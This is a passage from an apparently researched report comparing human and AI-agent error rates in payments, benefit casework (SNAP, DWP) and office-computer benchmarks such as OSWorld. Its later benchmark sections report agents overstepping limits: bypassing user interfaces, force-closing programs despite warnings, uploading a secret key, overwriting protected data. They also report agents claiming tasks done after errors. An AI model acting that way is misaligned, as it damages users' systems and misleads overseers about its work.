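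Some companies hire recovery auditors, who search past payments for invoices paid twice and often keep a share of what they recover. There seems to be no well-documented public rate from these audits that gives both the number of duplicates and the number of payments searched, even though duplicate supplier payments ought to be easier to count. Any such rate would combine errors by clerks, who may enter an invoice twice, with errors by suppliers, who may send it twice under different numbers. It would also leave out duplicates that the software or the approver stopped before payment.

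No public source appears to give an error rate for bank operators alone, either before or after a colleague checks the payment. The return statistics combine operators' errors with everyone else's, and the Citi cases show only what kinds of error operators can make. An employer who wants a human baseline for an AI agent that pays suppliers will probably have to measure it in-house, by recording every payment the approver sends back and every one that later proves wrong.

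### Rates by payment and by pound

Even a careful measurement could rank offices differently depending on whether it counts the errors or the amount of money sent to wrong accounts. Suppose two offices each make 10,000 payments a year, worth £10 million in total. Office A sends 50 payments of £1,000 to wrong accounts and gets none of the money back. Office B sends only five to wrong accounts, but one of them is for £400,000.

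| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 50 | 5 |
| Share of payments wrong | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Money sent to wrong accounts | £50,000 | £404,000 |
| Share of money sent to wrong accounts | 0.5% | 4.04% |
| Share of money lost if B recovers the £400,000 | 0.5% | 0.04% |

Office B has a tenth of the error rate but loses about eight times as much money. If the recipient of the £400,000 returns it, Office B does better on both measures, even though its staff did exactly the same work.

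The error rate by money is also unstable from year to year. Without the one large error, Office B would have sent 0.04% of its money to the wrong place. A manager who compared an agent's first year with that office's worst year would largely be comparing the agent with a single error.

A payment system with a lower error rate can still put more money at risk. The Federal Reserve counted 34.2 billion ACH payments in 2021, worth about $2,500 each on average, and 387.7 million wire transfers, worth about $3.7 million each. If one ACH payment in 10,000 and one wire in 100,000 went wrong, and errors were equally likely for payments of every size, the faulty ACH payments would total about $8.7 billion and the faulty wires about $14.4 billion. A bank therefore has reason to spend more on checking a wire than an ACH payment, even if its wire staff already make fewer errors.

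Neither measure covers all the consequences of an error. Gandel and Franklin write that the Revlon transfer also led to large fines, orders from regulators to repair Citigroup's controls, and the removal of the bank's chief executive.

### AI agents that make payments

No bank or payment company seems to have published a measured rate of wrong payments by AI agents in 2025 or 2026. Tests of customer-service agents record wrong refunds and charges, but only in simulated shops. Accounting tests by Mercor and others mostly score calculations and ledger entries. A comparison between agents and people who make payments therefore lacks measurements for both.

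Part of the difficulty is that a test needs many payments. If an agent made 1,200 independent payments without an error, a tester could say with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 0.25%, about the level of administrative returns in the 2006 data. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free payments. A company can reach that number within months or years of normal business, but probably only after it has trusted the agent with real money.

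Ordinary payments would also make a poor test of the errors that cost most. Citi's two best-known errors came from awkward jobs: a loan that only some of the lenders were leaving, and a stuck payment handled on an unfamiliar screen. An agent could process 30,000 routine invoices correctly without encountering anything similar. A better test would include such cases and report them separately, along with whether the agent stopped to ask for help. The people who normally approve payments could review the agent's payments in the same test, to measure how many of its errors they catch.

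## Benefit offices: official estimates of caseworkers' errors

Banks publish no error rate for their operators, but some governments publish something close to one for benefits staff. Every year they re-examine a sample of cases and estimate how much money their offices paid wrongly. Casework is harder than typing because a caseworker has to read payslips and rent agreements, decide which rules apply and work out how much a household should get.

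### How the US measures errors in food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) gives low-income households money each month for groceries. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees it, while state agencies decide who qualifies and for how much. They measure errors in five steps:

1. Each month, the state draws a random sample of households that receive SNAP. States review about 50,000 cases a year between them, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*.
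2. A state reviewer works through each case again, interviews the household and calculates what it should have received. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, note that reviewers get more time and information per case than the original caseworkers.
3. The reviewer compares the correct benefit with the actual one. Small differences don't count. The limit was $57 a month in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. If a difference exceeds the limit, all of it counts.
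4. Federal staff review about a third of the state's cases again and adjust the state's error rate.
5. USDA adds the overpayments to the underpayments and divides by all the benefits paid.

Because of the last step, errors in opposite directions can't cancel out, whereas they could in the account balances that Penrose compared. If two households are each due $300, and one gets $400 and the other $200, the state has spent the right total but has an error rate of 33%.

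In June, USDA (2026) announced a national SNAP payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, break this down into 9.28% overpaid and 1.33% underpaid. State rates ranged from 2.47% in South Dakota to 23.15% in Alaska.

Some states' error rates change too much from year to year for caseworkers' accuracy to be the explanation. New Jersey's rose from 6.24% in 2022 to 35.70% in 2023, then fell to 14.33% in 2024 and 6.86% in 2025. In 2023, a residual category that includes arithmetic and reporting rules accounted for 76% of the money in error in New Jersey, compared with 14% nationally. Bauer and Schanzenbach explain that a procedural fault can make a household's entire benefit count as an error, even if the household was eligible. A single faulty procedure, repeated in thousands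 of cases, is therefore a likely cause of the 2023 increase.

### Agency errors and household errors

The latest detailed breakdown is in USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025). The figures are shares of all benefits paid.

| Who caused the error | Overpaid | Underpaid | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | 5.29% | 1.35% | 6.65% |
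| Household | 4.66% | 0.29% | 4.93% |
| Other | 0.09% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| Total | 10.03% | 1.64% | 11.68% |

Agencies caused 57% of errors by dollar value, including 82% of the underpayments. The split may be closer to even now. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) describes a survey in which state agencies attributed errors about equally to recipients and administrators.

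Only the agency's share of the errors is relevant to replacing a caseworker. If a household forgets to report a pay rise, even a perfect caseworker or AI agent relying on the household's report will pay the wrong amount. Either might prevent some of these errors with access to employers' wage records.

The overall error rate can mislead anyone comparing offices. Massachusetts and Virginia both had a rate of 9.86% in 2023, but agency errors accounted for 2.12 percentage points of it in Massachusetts and 5.57 in Virginia. An AI agent with an error rate of 4% would do better than the agency in Virginia but worse than the one in Massachusetts.

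Even the agency's part covers more than caseworkers' errors, because it includes faults in the software they use. It is also a residual rate, and it measures a share of money, not of households. About 16% of households received a wrong amount in 2023. If agencies caused the same share of these cases as of the money in error, about 9% of households received a wrong amount because of the agency.

More than half of the money in error came from mistakes about income. Reviewers found 45% of errors in the case file, 35% by asking the household and 20% through outside contacts. A test that scored an AI agent against old case files would probably cover many of the errors made by the agency but few of those made by households, which is roughly what an employer would want.

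The headline payment error rate combines fraud by recipients with honest mistakes by recipients and staff. USDA (2025) acknowledged that it isn't a fraud rate when announcing the previous year's figure. The rate also leaves out one of the main kinds of fraud, in which a household receives the correct benefit and illegally sells it for cash. The Congressional Research Service describes SNAP fraud as rare, based on the available data.

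### Official error in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits and pensions to about 24 million people. A specialist team checks a sample of claims, and DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) sorts the wrong payments into three kinds:

- **Fraud:** the claimant gave wrong information or failed to report a change, should have known that it mattered, and there is evidence or suspicion of intent.
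- **Claimant error:** the claimant did the same, but nobody suspects intent.
- **Official error:** DWP, a local authority or the tax office failed to act, acted late or assessed the claim wrongly, and nobody outside materially contributed.

In the financial year ending 2026, DWP overpaid 3.2% of its £308.6 billion in spending. Fraud accounted for 2.2 percentage points, claimant error for 0.6 and official error for 0.4. DWP also underpaid 0.4%, a figure that covers only official error because underpayments caused by claimant error are now reported in a separate publication. Overpayments and underpayments from official error together came to about £2.3 billion, or 0.7% of spending.

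The table gives official-error rates for the benefits in the latest round of checks. The last column adds the two rates, as SNAP does.

| Benefit | Overpaid | Underpaid | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Pension | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Personal Independence Payment | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Housing Benefit | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Universal Credit | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Disability Living Allowance | 0.4% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
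| Pension Credit | 2.0% | 1.3% | 3.3% |

DWP directly measures only five or six benefits a year, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026). It reuses old rates for the rest. For example, the official-error rate for Jobseeker's Allowance, 1.2% for both overpayments and underpayments, dates from 2017–18. The table's figures for Housing Benefit and Disability Living Allowance also include some groups of claimants that DWP last checked in earlier years.

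Pension Credit has about ten times the official-error rate of the State Pension, although the same department pays both to people of similar age. The State Pension depends mainly on a person's National Insurance record, while Pension Credit depends on income, savings and household circumstances, with extra amounts for things like severe disability. Unpaid extra amounts caused more than half of the Pension Credit underpayments. These are omissions, which Panko found almost impossible for inspectors to spot in spreadsheets.

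Official error includes mistakes that today's staff didn't make. The largest cause of State Pension underpayments is errors in National Insurance records, many of them gaps left by a scheme for carers that ran from 1978 to 2010. A clerk or an AI agent would calculate the wrong pension from such a record even after reading it correctly.

The agency error rate in SNAP is about nine times DWP's overall official-error rate, partly because nearly half of DWP's spending goes on the State Pension, which is unusually easy to get right. Universal Credit and Pension Credit are better comparisons because, like SNAP, they depend on income. Their official-error rates are still lower than SNAP's, even though SNAP ignores errors of up to about $50 a month. Some of the remaining gap may come from how the two systems assign blame, since DWP doesn't count an error as official if the claimant materially contributed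 to it.

British MPs have complained that DWP pays too little attention to its own mistakes. In a report quoted in Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*, they say that reducing official error is "largely within its own control". DWP aims to reduce fraud and error from 3.3% of spending to 2.8% by 2028–29. It could meet this target without reducing official error, because fraud and claimant error make up most of the total.

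### States that reviewed their own work

State employees carry out the first SNAP review, and a high error rate can cost their state money. Under rules dating from 2002, USDA can penalize a state if its rate is clearly above the national average for two years running. For 2023 it set penalties totaling about $102 million for seven states, the largest being Pennsylvania's at $39.5 million. To calculate a penalty, USDA multiplies the state's benefits by the part of its error rate above 6%, which was 10.61 percentage points for Pennsylvania, and charges a tenth of the result.

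A state can lower its measured error rate without falsifying any case. Suppose only errors above $54 count, and a reviewer who finds an error of $60 searches the file until an overlooked deduction brings it down to $50. The deduction may be real. But if the reviewer doesn't search equally hard for errors in cases that look correct, the state's measured rate will be too low.

Some states biased their quality control reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* treats misconduct in quality control as the main form of fraud by state agencies. USDA decided not to publish national error rates for 2015 and 2016 after a series of nationwide reviews of the quality control system's integrity, according to its *SNAP Quality Control Annual Reports*.

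| Official error rate | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.66% | 6.30% |
| Florida | 0.42% | 6.42% |
| Texas | 0.63% | 4.13% |
| Washington | 0.77% | 5.42% |

Washington's underpayment rate for 2014 was 0.00%, which is hard to believe of any large office. Florida's fifteenfold rise in three years is much easier to explain if the earlier figure was too low. The increases don't prove that these states had cheated, though, and payments may have become less accurate. Using the 2014 rates as a human baseline would have set an unfairly high standard for an AI agent.

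Federal staff still find more errors than the states do. In 2023 their checks raised the error rate in 46 of 53 states and territories and lowered it in five. This could happen without bias, because a second reviewer is more likely to find a missed error than to overturn one already found. Nationally, the checks raised the rate only from 11.02% to 11.68%.

### The 2025 law

The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, most states will have to pay a share from October 2027, based on their error rates. A state with an error rate below 6% will pay nothing. The share is 5% of benefits for rates from 6% to just under 8%, 10% for rates from 8% to just under 10%, and 15% for rates of 10% or more.

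USDA presents the law as a way to make states pay for their own waste. This aim is reasonable, since states previously had limited reason to spend money preventing errors in benefits that the federal government paid for. But states' error rates are measured too imprecisely for the steps in the scale. Bauer and Schanzenbach, who oppose the cost sharing, calculate that a typical state's 95% confidence interval is 4.4 percentage points wide, while the middle steps are only two points wide. With its 2023 results, California could have owed nothing or more than $2 billion, depending on which cases were sampled. The older penalties allow for this uncertainty by using the bottom of the confidence interval.

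Sampling error also makes it hard to tell whether states are improving. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that error rates fell by at least a percentage point in nearly a quarter of states between 2024 and 2025. If sampling error was as large as in 2023, about a quarter of states would have shown a drop that large even if no state's true rate had changed.

A late amendment to the law exempts states with error rates of 13.33% or more in 2025 from paying in the first year. New Jersey's improvement from 14.33% to 6.86% may therefore cost it roughly $100 million. The Cato Institute (2026) makes the same criticism using Hawaii, which reduced its rate from 20.94% to 6.68% in a year and became liable for payments it could have avoided by leaving its rate high.

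The error rate also leaves out people whom the state wrongly turns away. A caseworker unsure about a complicated case can protect the state's rate by rejecting it. USDA reviews denials, suspensions and terminations separately, and found fault with 44.52% of them in 2023. That figure includes failures to follow procedure, so many of the households may have been ineligible anyway. The new law does not make states pay for these errors.

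SNAP caseloads fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026. Corinth (2026), in *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing*, describes the concern that much of the decline came from states dropping eligible households to improve their error rates. Bergh and Rosenbaum, whose organization campaigns against the law, say that some states have made it harder for eligible families to get help. It is hard to tell how much such actions contributed to the decline, because the same law also cut SNAP in other ways.

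### Agent scores as targets

A company that sells an AI agent has similar incentives if its payment depends on the agent's error rate. Suppose 1,000 eligible households apply for a benefit. Agent A approves them all and pays 60 of them the wrong amount. Agent B rejects the 100 most complicated applications and pays 20 of the other 900 the wrong amount. If only payments count, A's error rate is 6% and B's is 2.2%. If wrongful rejections count too, B is wrong about 120 households, twice as many as A. An agent that passes difficult cases to a person does less harm than one that rejects them, but its score should still include how many it passes on.

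Whoever scores the agent should also have no stake in the result and examine its apparent successes as carefully as its failures. Otherwise a seller can argue away failures one at a time, as the SNAP reviewer did with the $60 error, and leave lucky passes unexamined.

A strict pass mark has the same problem with chance as the SNAP scale. If a buyer requires an error rate below 2% on a sample of 400 cases, an agent with a true rate of 2.5% will pass about 22% of the time. A seller who can submit five slightly different versions, each tested on a new sample, has about a 70% chance that at least one passes. The buyer can guard against this by requiring the top of the confidence interval to be below 2%, which means accepting no more than three errors in 400. The same agent would then pass only about 1% of the time. The older SNAP penalties use the bottom of the interval to give states the benefit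 of the doubt, but a buyer has no reason to do the same for an untested agent.

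## Office computer tasks: the people behind agent benchmark baselines

A reviewer can check a household's food benefit by recalculating it from the case file and the published rules. It is much harder to check the work of a secretary or personal assistant, who handles calendars, email, travel and forms. For example, an assistant asked to book a train to a meeting might pick one that arrives ten minutes before the start. Some managers would call that an error, while others would prefer it to an earlier train.

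Researchers have measured error rates for work that resembles parts of the job. Typing passport details into a visa form is single entry, so the pooled error rate of 0.29% of fields is a reasonable guide. Finding the agreed price in a long email thread is closer to record abstraction, which has a pooled rate of 6.57%. Neither rate covers double-booked rooms or unanswered emails. Managers probably fix most such errors without recording them, and a changed booking in the office's records may mean either that the assistant got the date wrong or that the meeting moved. To measure an assistant's error rate, someone would have to log every request, ask what the manager wanted and check the result some days later.

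To test AI agents on office work, researchers write a fixed set of computer tasks, each with a result that a program can check, and ask some people to try them. These people have mostly been students, newcomers to the software or members of the team that wrote the test, rather than office assistants doing their own jobs.

### The students behind 72.36%

A widely quoted human baseline comes from *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 369 tasks for a desktop computer with a web browser, an email program, spreadsheets, an image editor and other common software. In one task, the user makes the text on a slide bold and adds notes. About a quarter of the tasks need more than one program. Afterwards, a script checks the files and settings to determine whether the task succeeded. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for example because the program lacks the feature, and the correct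 response is to say so.

People succeeded on 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. They were computer science students with basic computer skills who had never seen the tasks or the software.

The success rate works out to exactly 267 of the 369 tasks, and the rates for each type of software also work out to whole numbers of tasks, so apparently only one attempt at each task counted. If so, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 77%, and a different group of students might have done better or worse.

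| Time a person needed | Tasks | Human success rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | 106 | 84.91% | 16 |
| 1 to 3 minutes | 148 | 81.08% | 28 |
| Over 3 minutes | 115 | 49.57% | 58 |

(The numbers of tasks and failures were calculated from the published percentages.) More than half of the failures were on the slowest tasks, but this may exaggerate the effect of length. Some tasks may be in the slow group because the student struggled, for example by spending a long time looking for the right menu.

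Xie and colleagues give some idea of why people failed. People often made careless errors, or slips in Reason's terms, in repetitive work such as copying, pasting and editing many spreadsheet cells. They also had trouble with tasks that are easiest to do by typing commands, such as recording the processor's activity for 30 seconds, probably because they didn't know how. Some students may also have failed the impossible tasks, because a newcomer can't easily tell a missing feature from one they haven't found.

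Unfamiliar software probably doesn't explain all of the students' failures. They succeeded on 70.5% of tasks with everyday programs such as a browser and a media player, and on 73.5% of tasks with a code editor and an image editor. If unfamiliarity had been the main problem, they would probably have done better with the everyday programs. Even so, an assistant who uses the same email program and spreadsheet every day would presumably beat the students' overall success rate.

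The human success rate also depends on the choice of tasks. Xie and colleagues also had people try 100 tasks from WebArena, an earlier test that uses only websites, under the same conditions, and the participants succeeded on 88%.

### Repaired tasks and an old human score

In *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), XLANG Lab, the research group that maintains OSWorld, describes a large repair of the test. About ten people spent two months on more than 300 reported problems. Some tasks had broken because websites had changed or started blocking automated visitors. Others had ambiguous instructions, or scripts that marked correct work as wrong. One task asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, but the script accepted only one of two reasonable treatments of the blank line between them.

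XLANG Lab mostly changed the scoring scripts and left the tasks alone where it could, to keep new scores comparable with old ones. But it apparently didn't retest people. Its announcement compares the new agent scores with the human figure of about 72% from the original study, and the project page, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, still gives 72.36%.

The students were therefore scored under the old rules and the agents under the new ones. Xie and colleagues fixed faults they noticed during the human trial, but the later repairs show that many remained. Some of the 102 student attempts marked as failures may have been correct. If the new scripts passed a third of those 102, the human success rate would be about 82%.

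A much less important change is that XLANG Lab lets testers leave out eight tasks that use Google Drive, because they often fail to load. The students' success rate on the other 361 tasks was between 71.7% and 74.0%, depending on how they did on those eight.

### Agents that pass the human score

The best agent that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 succeeded on 12.24% of tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results updated in August 2026, lists an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed at 90.2%. Claude Fable 5, the best model working without extra agent software, scored 86.0%. The top agent therefore failed about 10% of tasks, while the students failed 28%.

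Agent S3 was the first to pass the human score, with 72.6% in December 2025, but it made ten attempts at each task and then picked one, an advantage that an office worker lacks. With a single attempt, it averaged 66.0%. An agent that made only one attempt passed the students' score in February 2026, with 74.5%.

Agents can now complete more short, self-contained computer tasks than computer science students who are new to the software. The lead is too large to be due to chance, and agents would still be ahead even if the students' true score were 82%. An employer can learn much less from this result about how an agent compares with an experienced assistant. The students had no chance to practise, while XLANG Lab says the leading models in 2025 succeeded mainly because they were trained on extensive records of people using computers.

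An agent can also pass a task while doing harm along the way. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their scripts mostly check the requested result and do little to detect unnecessary damage. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) describes a test that instead scores more than 2,800 intermediate steps in over 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test and 83.4% on OSWorld.

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that agents could take tens of minutes to do tasks that people usually finish in a few minutes. Newer agents are probably faster.

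The best agents now make few errors in ordinary office software. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports scores of 98% for three models on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The models saw only screenshots and worked by clicking and typing. They lost points mostly by misreading the screen, and then usually reported the work as done, so a manager who relied on that report would not learn of the error.

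### Newcomers to business software

OSWorld has few of the business systems that large companies use for expenses, leave and customer records. Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues (2025) at UiPath, which sells automation software, built imitations of several well-known ones for their test, *UI-CUBE*. It has 136 simple tasks, such as choosing a date from a pop-up calendar, and 90 complex ones. The people who tried the tasks had never used the applications before.

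| Tasks | Human success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 97.9% | 5.6 |
| Copying data between sources | 53.3% | 72.9 |
| Business processes, such as removing duplicate customers | 50.0% | 75.4 |
| Salesforce (customer records) | 62.5% | 55.5 |
| Concur (expenses and travel) | 50.0% | 34.1 |
| SAP (stock) | 50.0% | 33.6 |
| Workday (leave requests and staff details) | 62.5% | 14.3 |
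| Kanban board (project tasks) | 100.0% | 3.8 |

Success rates for the groups of simple tasks ranged from 90% to 100%. Cristescu and colleagues give an overall rate of 61.2% for the complex tasks, but this is a plain average that includes the Kanban board, which their results table lists as simple. Without it, the average is 54.7%. The figures for single applications are also very rough because each is based on only eight tasks. A rate of 62.5% probably means five successes, and one more would have made it 75%.

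For some tasks, people had to type their answers in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. This added a difficulty unrelated to office work, because JSON needs quotation marks, commas and brackets in exactly the right places, and the test rejected badly formatted answers without checking their content. Someone who found every correct sales figure could fail because of a missing comma. AI models write JSON routinely, so the requirement put only the people at a disadvantage.

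Cristescu and colleagues also blame complicated instructions, unfamiliar applications and the length of the tasks. Some tasks took more than 150 steps, and one mistake could spoil the whole result.

Task length can't fully explain the lower success rates on complex tasks. If every step were equally likely to go wrong and a single error ruined the task, the 97.9% success rate on simple tasks would imply an error rate of about 0.4% per step. At that rate, people would complete about 75% of the business-process tasks, but they completed only 50%. They would complete about 95% of the Workday tasks, which are fairly short, but completed only 62.5%. The steps in the complex tasks must have been harder, or the answers harder to submit.

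The agents did far worse than people in 2025, scoring 67% to 85% on simple tasks and 9% to 19% on complex ones. Cristescu and colleagues call the human rate of 61.2% a realistic ceiling for current AI systems, which seems wrong because there is no obvious reason an agent couldn't do better than a person on their first day with the software. They also cite WorkArena++, a test built on the business software ServiceNow, in which people succeeded on 93.9% of tasks after minimal training. The tasks were different, but the gap suggests that even a short introduction can help a lot.

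Most offices show a new assistant how the expense system works, let them ask a colleague and expect some errors in the first week. An employer would rarely judge the assistant by their first attempt at using it.

### Workflows that take an hour or more

In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released *OSWorld 2.0*, a much harder test with 108 tasks. A skilled person would take a median of about 1.6 hours to finish each task, roughly 48 times as long as in the first version. Many of the tasks look like a real assistant's work.

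In one, the agent has to file an expense claim:

1. It reads the company's guide to account codes and required documents.
2. It collects receipts from an email account and matches them with charges on a bank statement.
3. It finds the employee's details in an earlier claim.
4. It revises the claim when a new email arrives halfway through.
5. It asks the user about an inconsistency in the evidence, then checks the claim and submits it.

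The main human figure for this test is a completion time, so it can't serve as an error rate. Two people from the project timed each task and recorded an estimate for a skilled user. An office worker might take much less time if they file such claims every week, or more if they have to answer the phone.

A success rate for the project's own staff would mean little anyway, because two of them worked through every task to check that it was solvable. The team then revised or removed tasks that turned out to be ambiguous or impossible, so the staff's success rate on the remaining tasks should be close to 100% by design, as it should be for the accountants who wrote Mercor's test.

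Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, such as the correct total or the right attachment. Agents receive two scores. According to Epoch AI, one counts a task as complete only if every checkpoint passes, and the other, the partial score, is the average share of checkpoints that pass. Steel.dev lists newer results alongside the partial scores.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
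| Claude Opus 4.8, the best at launch | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The results for the two newer agents come from their developers. Anthropic also changed some of the tasks and the grading for Claude Fable 5.1, so its score, which appears to be double the launch score, isn't directly comparable with it.

A partial score can make an agent look more useful than it is. Claude Fable 5.1 must have passed an average of about 62% of the checkpoints on the tasks it didn't complete. The accounts department will probably return an expense claim that is 62% right, and someone will then have to find the errors.

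Agents also do better when they can take more steps. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.7 a partial score of 20.3% with a limit of 150 steps and 49.1% with a limit of 500. Newer agents may already be faster than people. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task in a simulation. People take an estimated 1.6 hours, but that is the time to finish the task, so an employer would have to add the time to check and complete the agent's work.

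### How agents fail at long tasks

The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* could usually click the right buttons and write working code. They failed mainly because they lost track of what the task required. They forgot instructions about file names or formats, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They also submitted work without checking it properly. The models the researchers analysed spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors.

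GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed the same purchase-order task in different ways. During the task, new chat messages change the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 left the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed one colleague's approval.

Some agents also caused damage that had little to do with the task. One uploaded a project that contained a secret access key. Another saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free disk space, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and filled the disk. A third kept force-closing a word processor and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. In about a third of 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the user interface, for example by reading data directly from the program behind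 a web page. A human assistant who did this with a company's bank portal might get in trouble with the security team, even if the answer was right.

Of the tasks that should take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents, and 44% were hard. In one booking task, an advertisement drifts across the screen. A person can easily close it, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the close button used to be.

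The models that failed in these ways have since been replaced, and the higher scores of newer agents suggest that some of these failures have become rarer. There is also no human success rate, so it is unclear how many people would miss the chat message or forget the file name after an hour and a half of the same work.

### People who use AI themselves

Because people now use AI for long tasks, researchers who want a human baseline face a problem that barely existed in 2024. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) says that human baselines without AI help are rare in tests of agents. Its own human participants could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.8.

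The work in this test is more technical than an office errand. The participant interviews a simulated business user to find out what the business needs, then builds an AI agent to do the job. One agent has to compare supplier invoices with contracts and flag anything unusual. Two people attempted every task, with a flexible limit of four hours. Srivastava and colleagues compared their results with those of an agent that used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, with no person involved. Scores run from 0 to 1.

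| Job of the agent to be built | Two people with AI | AI alone, average |
|---|---|---|
| Checking supplier invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarizing customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Finding policy violations in documents | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions about customer records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
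| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

Across the seven tasks, the people averaged about 0.58 and the AI alone about 0.54. The two human attempts at the same task differed by about 0.17 on average, roughly four times the gap between the people and the AI, so a different pair of people could easily have reversed the result. The comparison also excludes the AI's failed builds, which makes the AI look more dependable than it was.

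The clearest human advantage was in asking questions. People drew out 83% of the requirements that the simulated business user knew, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 4.8 alone and 65% for the best model tested.

These scores roughly measure what a person adds to Claude Opus 4.8, which is useful to a company whose staff already work this way. To measure what the same people could do unaided, researchers would have to ban AI, but that would make the test less like the job, and they would have to watch participants closely to enforce the ban.

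The students who tried OSWorld in 2024 had little to gain from cheating with an agent, since the best one completed just over one task in ten. Agents now complete nine in ten, so if XLANG Lab retested people on the repaired tasks, it would have to stop them from using agents to do the work.

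## How the errors of people and agents differ

An AI agent with the same error rate as a clerk can be easier or harder to work with. The clerk may make mistakes every month on invoices from the same two or three awkward suppliers, and colleagues learn to check those invoices. The agent may enter the same invoice correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, or enter everything correctly for months and then misread every date after a supplier changes its invoice layout.

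### The same task twice

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested how well agents repeat their own results. They ran agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task in two tests. One was GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant that searches the web and works with files. The other was a set of 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. (They left out 24 more airline tasks because other researchers had found faults in them.)

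Their measure of repeatability is called outcome consistency. For each task t, they take p_t, the share of the five attempts that succeeded, and then average over all T tasks:

C = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²

| Successes in five attempts | Score for the task |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score, because the formula measures only whether results repeat. That sounds perverse, but it separates two agents that an average would treat as equal. An agent that always gets the same 60% of invoices right scores 1, while one with a 60% chance of success on every invoice would approach 0.04 over many attempts. Only with the first can the office learn which invoices to give to a person. (Five attempts flatter an erratic agent somewhat. If every result were a coin toss, the average score would be 0.2.)

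Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where possible, but results still varied, probably because of small differences in how computers round numbers and divide up work. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The researchers also calculated an overall reliability score from consistency and other measures, such as how well an agent copes with reworded instructions and how well its stated confidence matches its results. This score improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy improved much more. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Most agents coped well when a tool failed or a date format changed, but some did noticeably worse when an instruction was reworded.

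The study used one software set-up for each test, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. On short questions, the best current models answer very consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% when success meant answering all four variants correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row.

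Most of that drop comes from asking four questions instead of one. The top five models averaged 96.9% on a single try, so they would get four independent questions all right about 88% of the time, even with each asked only once. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries and right four times out of four on 97.5% of questions. When it fails a question, it nearly always fails it again. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, fell from 74.8% to 60.9% on the same two measures. However, these models answered single questions without tools, and an agent has many more chances to make a mistake in an hour's work.

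Nobody seems to have measured how often clerks get the same result when they process the same routine item twice. The closest evidence comes from the specialist on Garza's team who went through the same papers twice and got results that didn't fully match.

*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) summarizes more than a century of research in which graders disagreed with one another and with their own earlier marks. In one study it cites, 28 people graded computing work using a shared list of criteria. They had almost no agreement with each other, and individuals were inconsistent when they graded the same work again. Grading needs much more judgment than copying an invoice number, so clerks should be more consistent. An employer could check this by asking the clerks who entered last year's invoices to enter some of them again in a test copy of the accounting system.

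### Errors with a common cause

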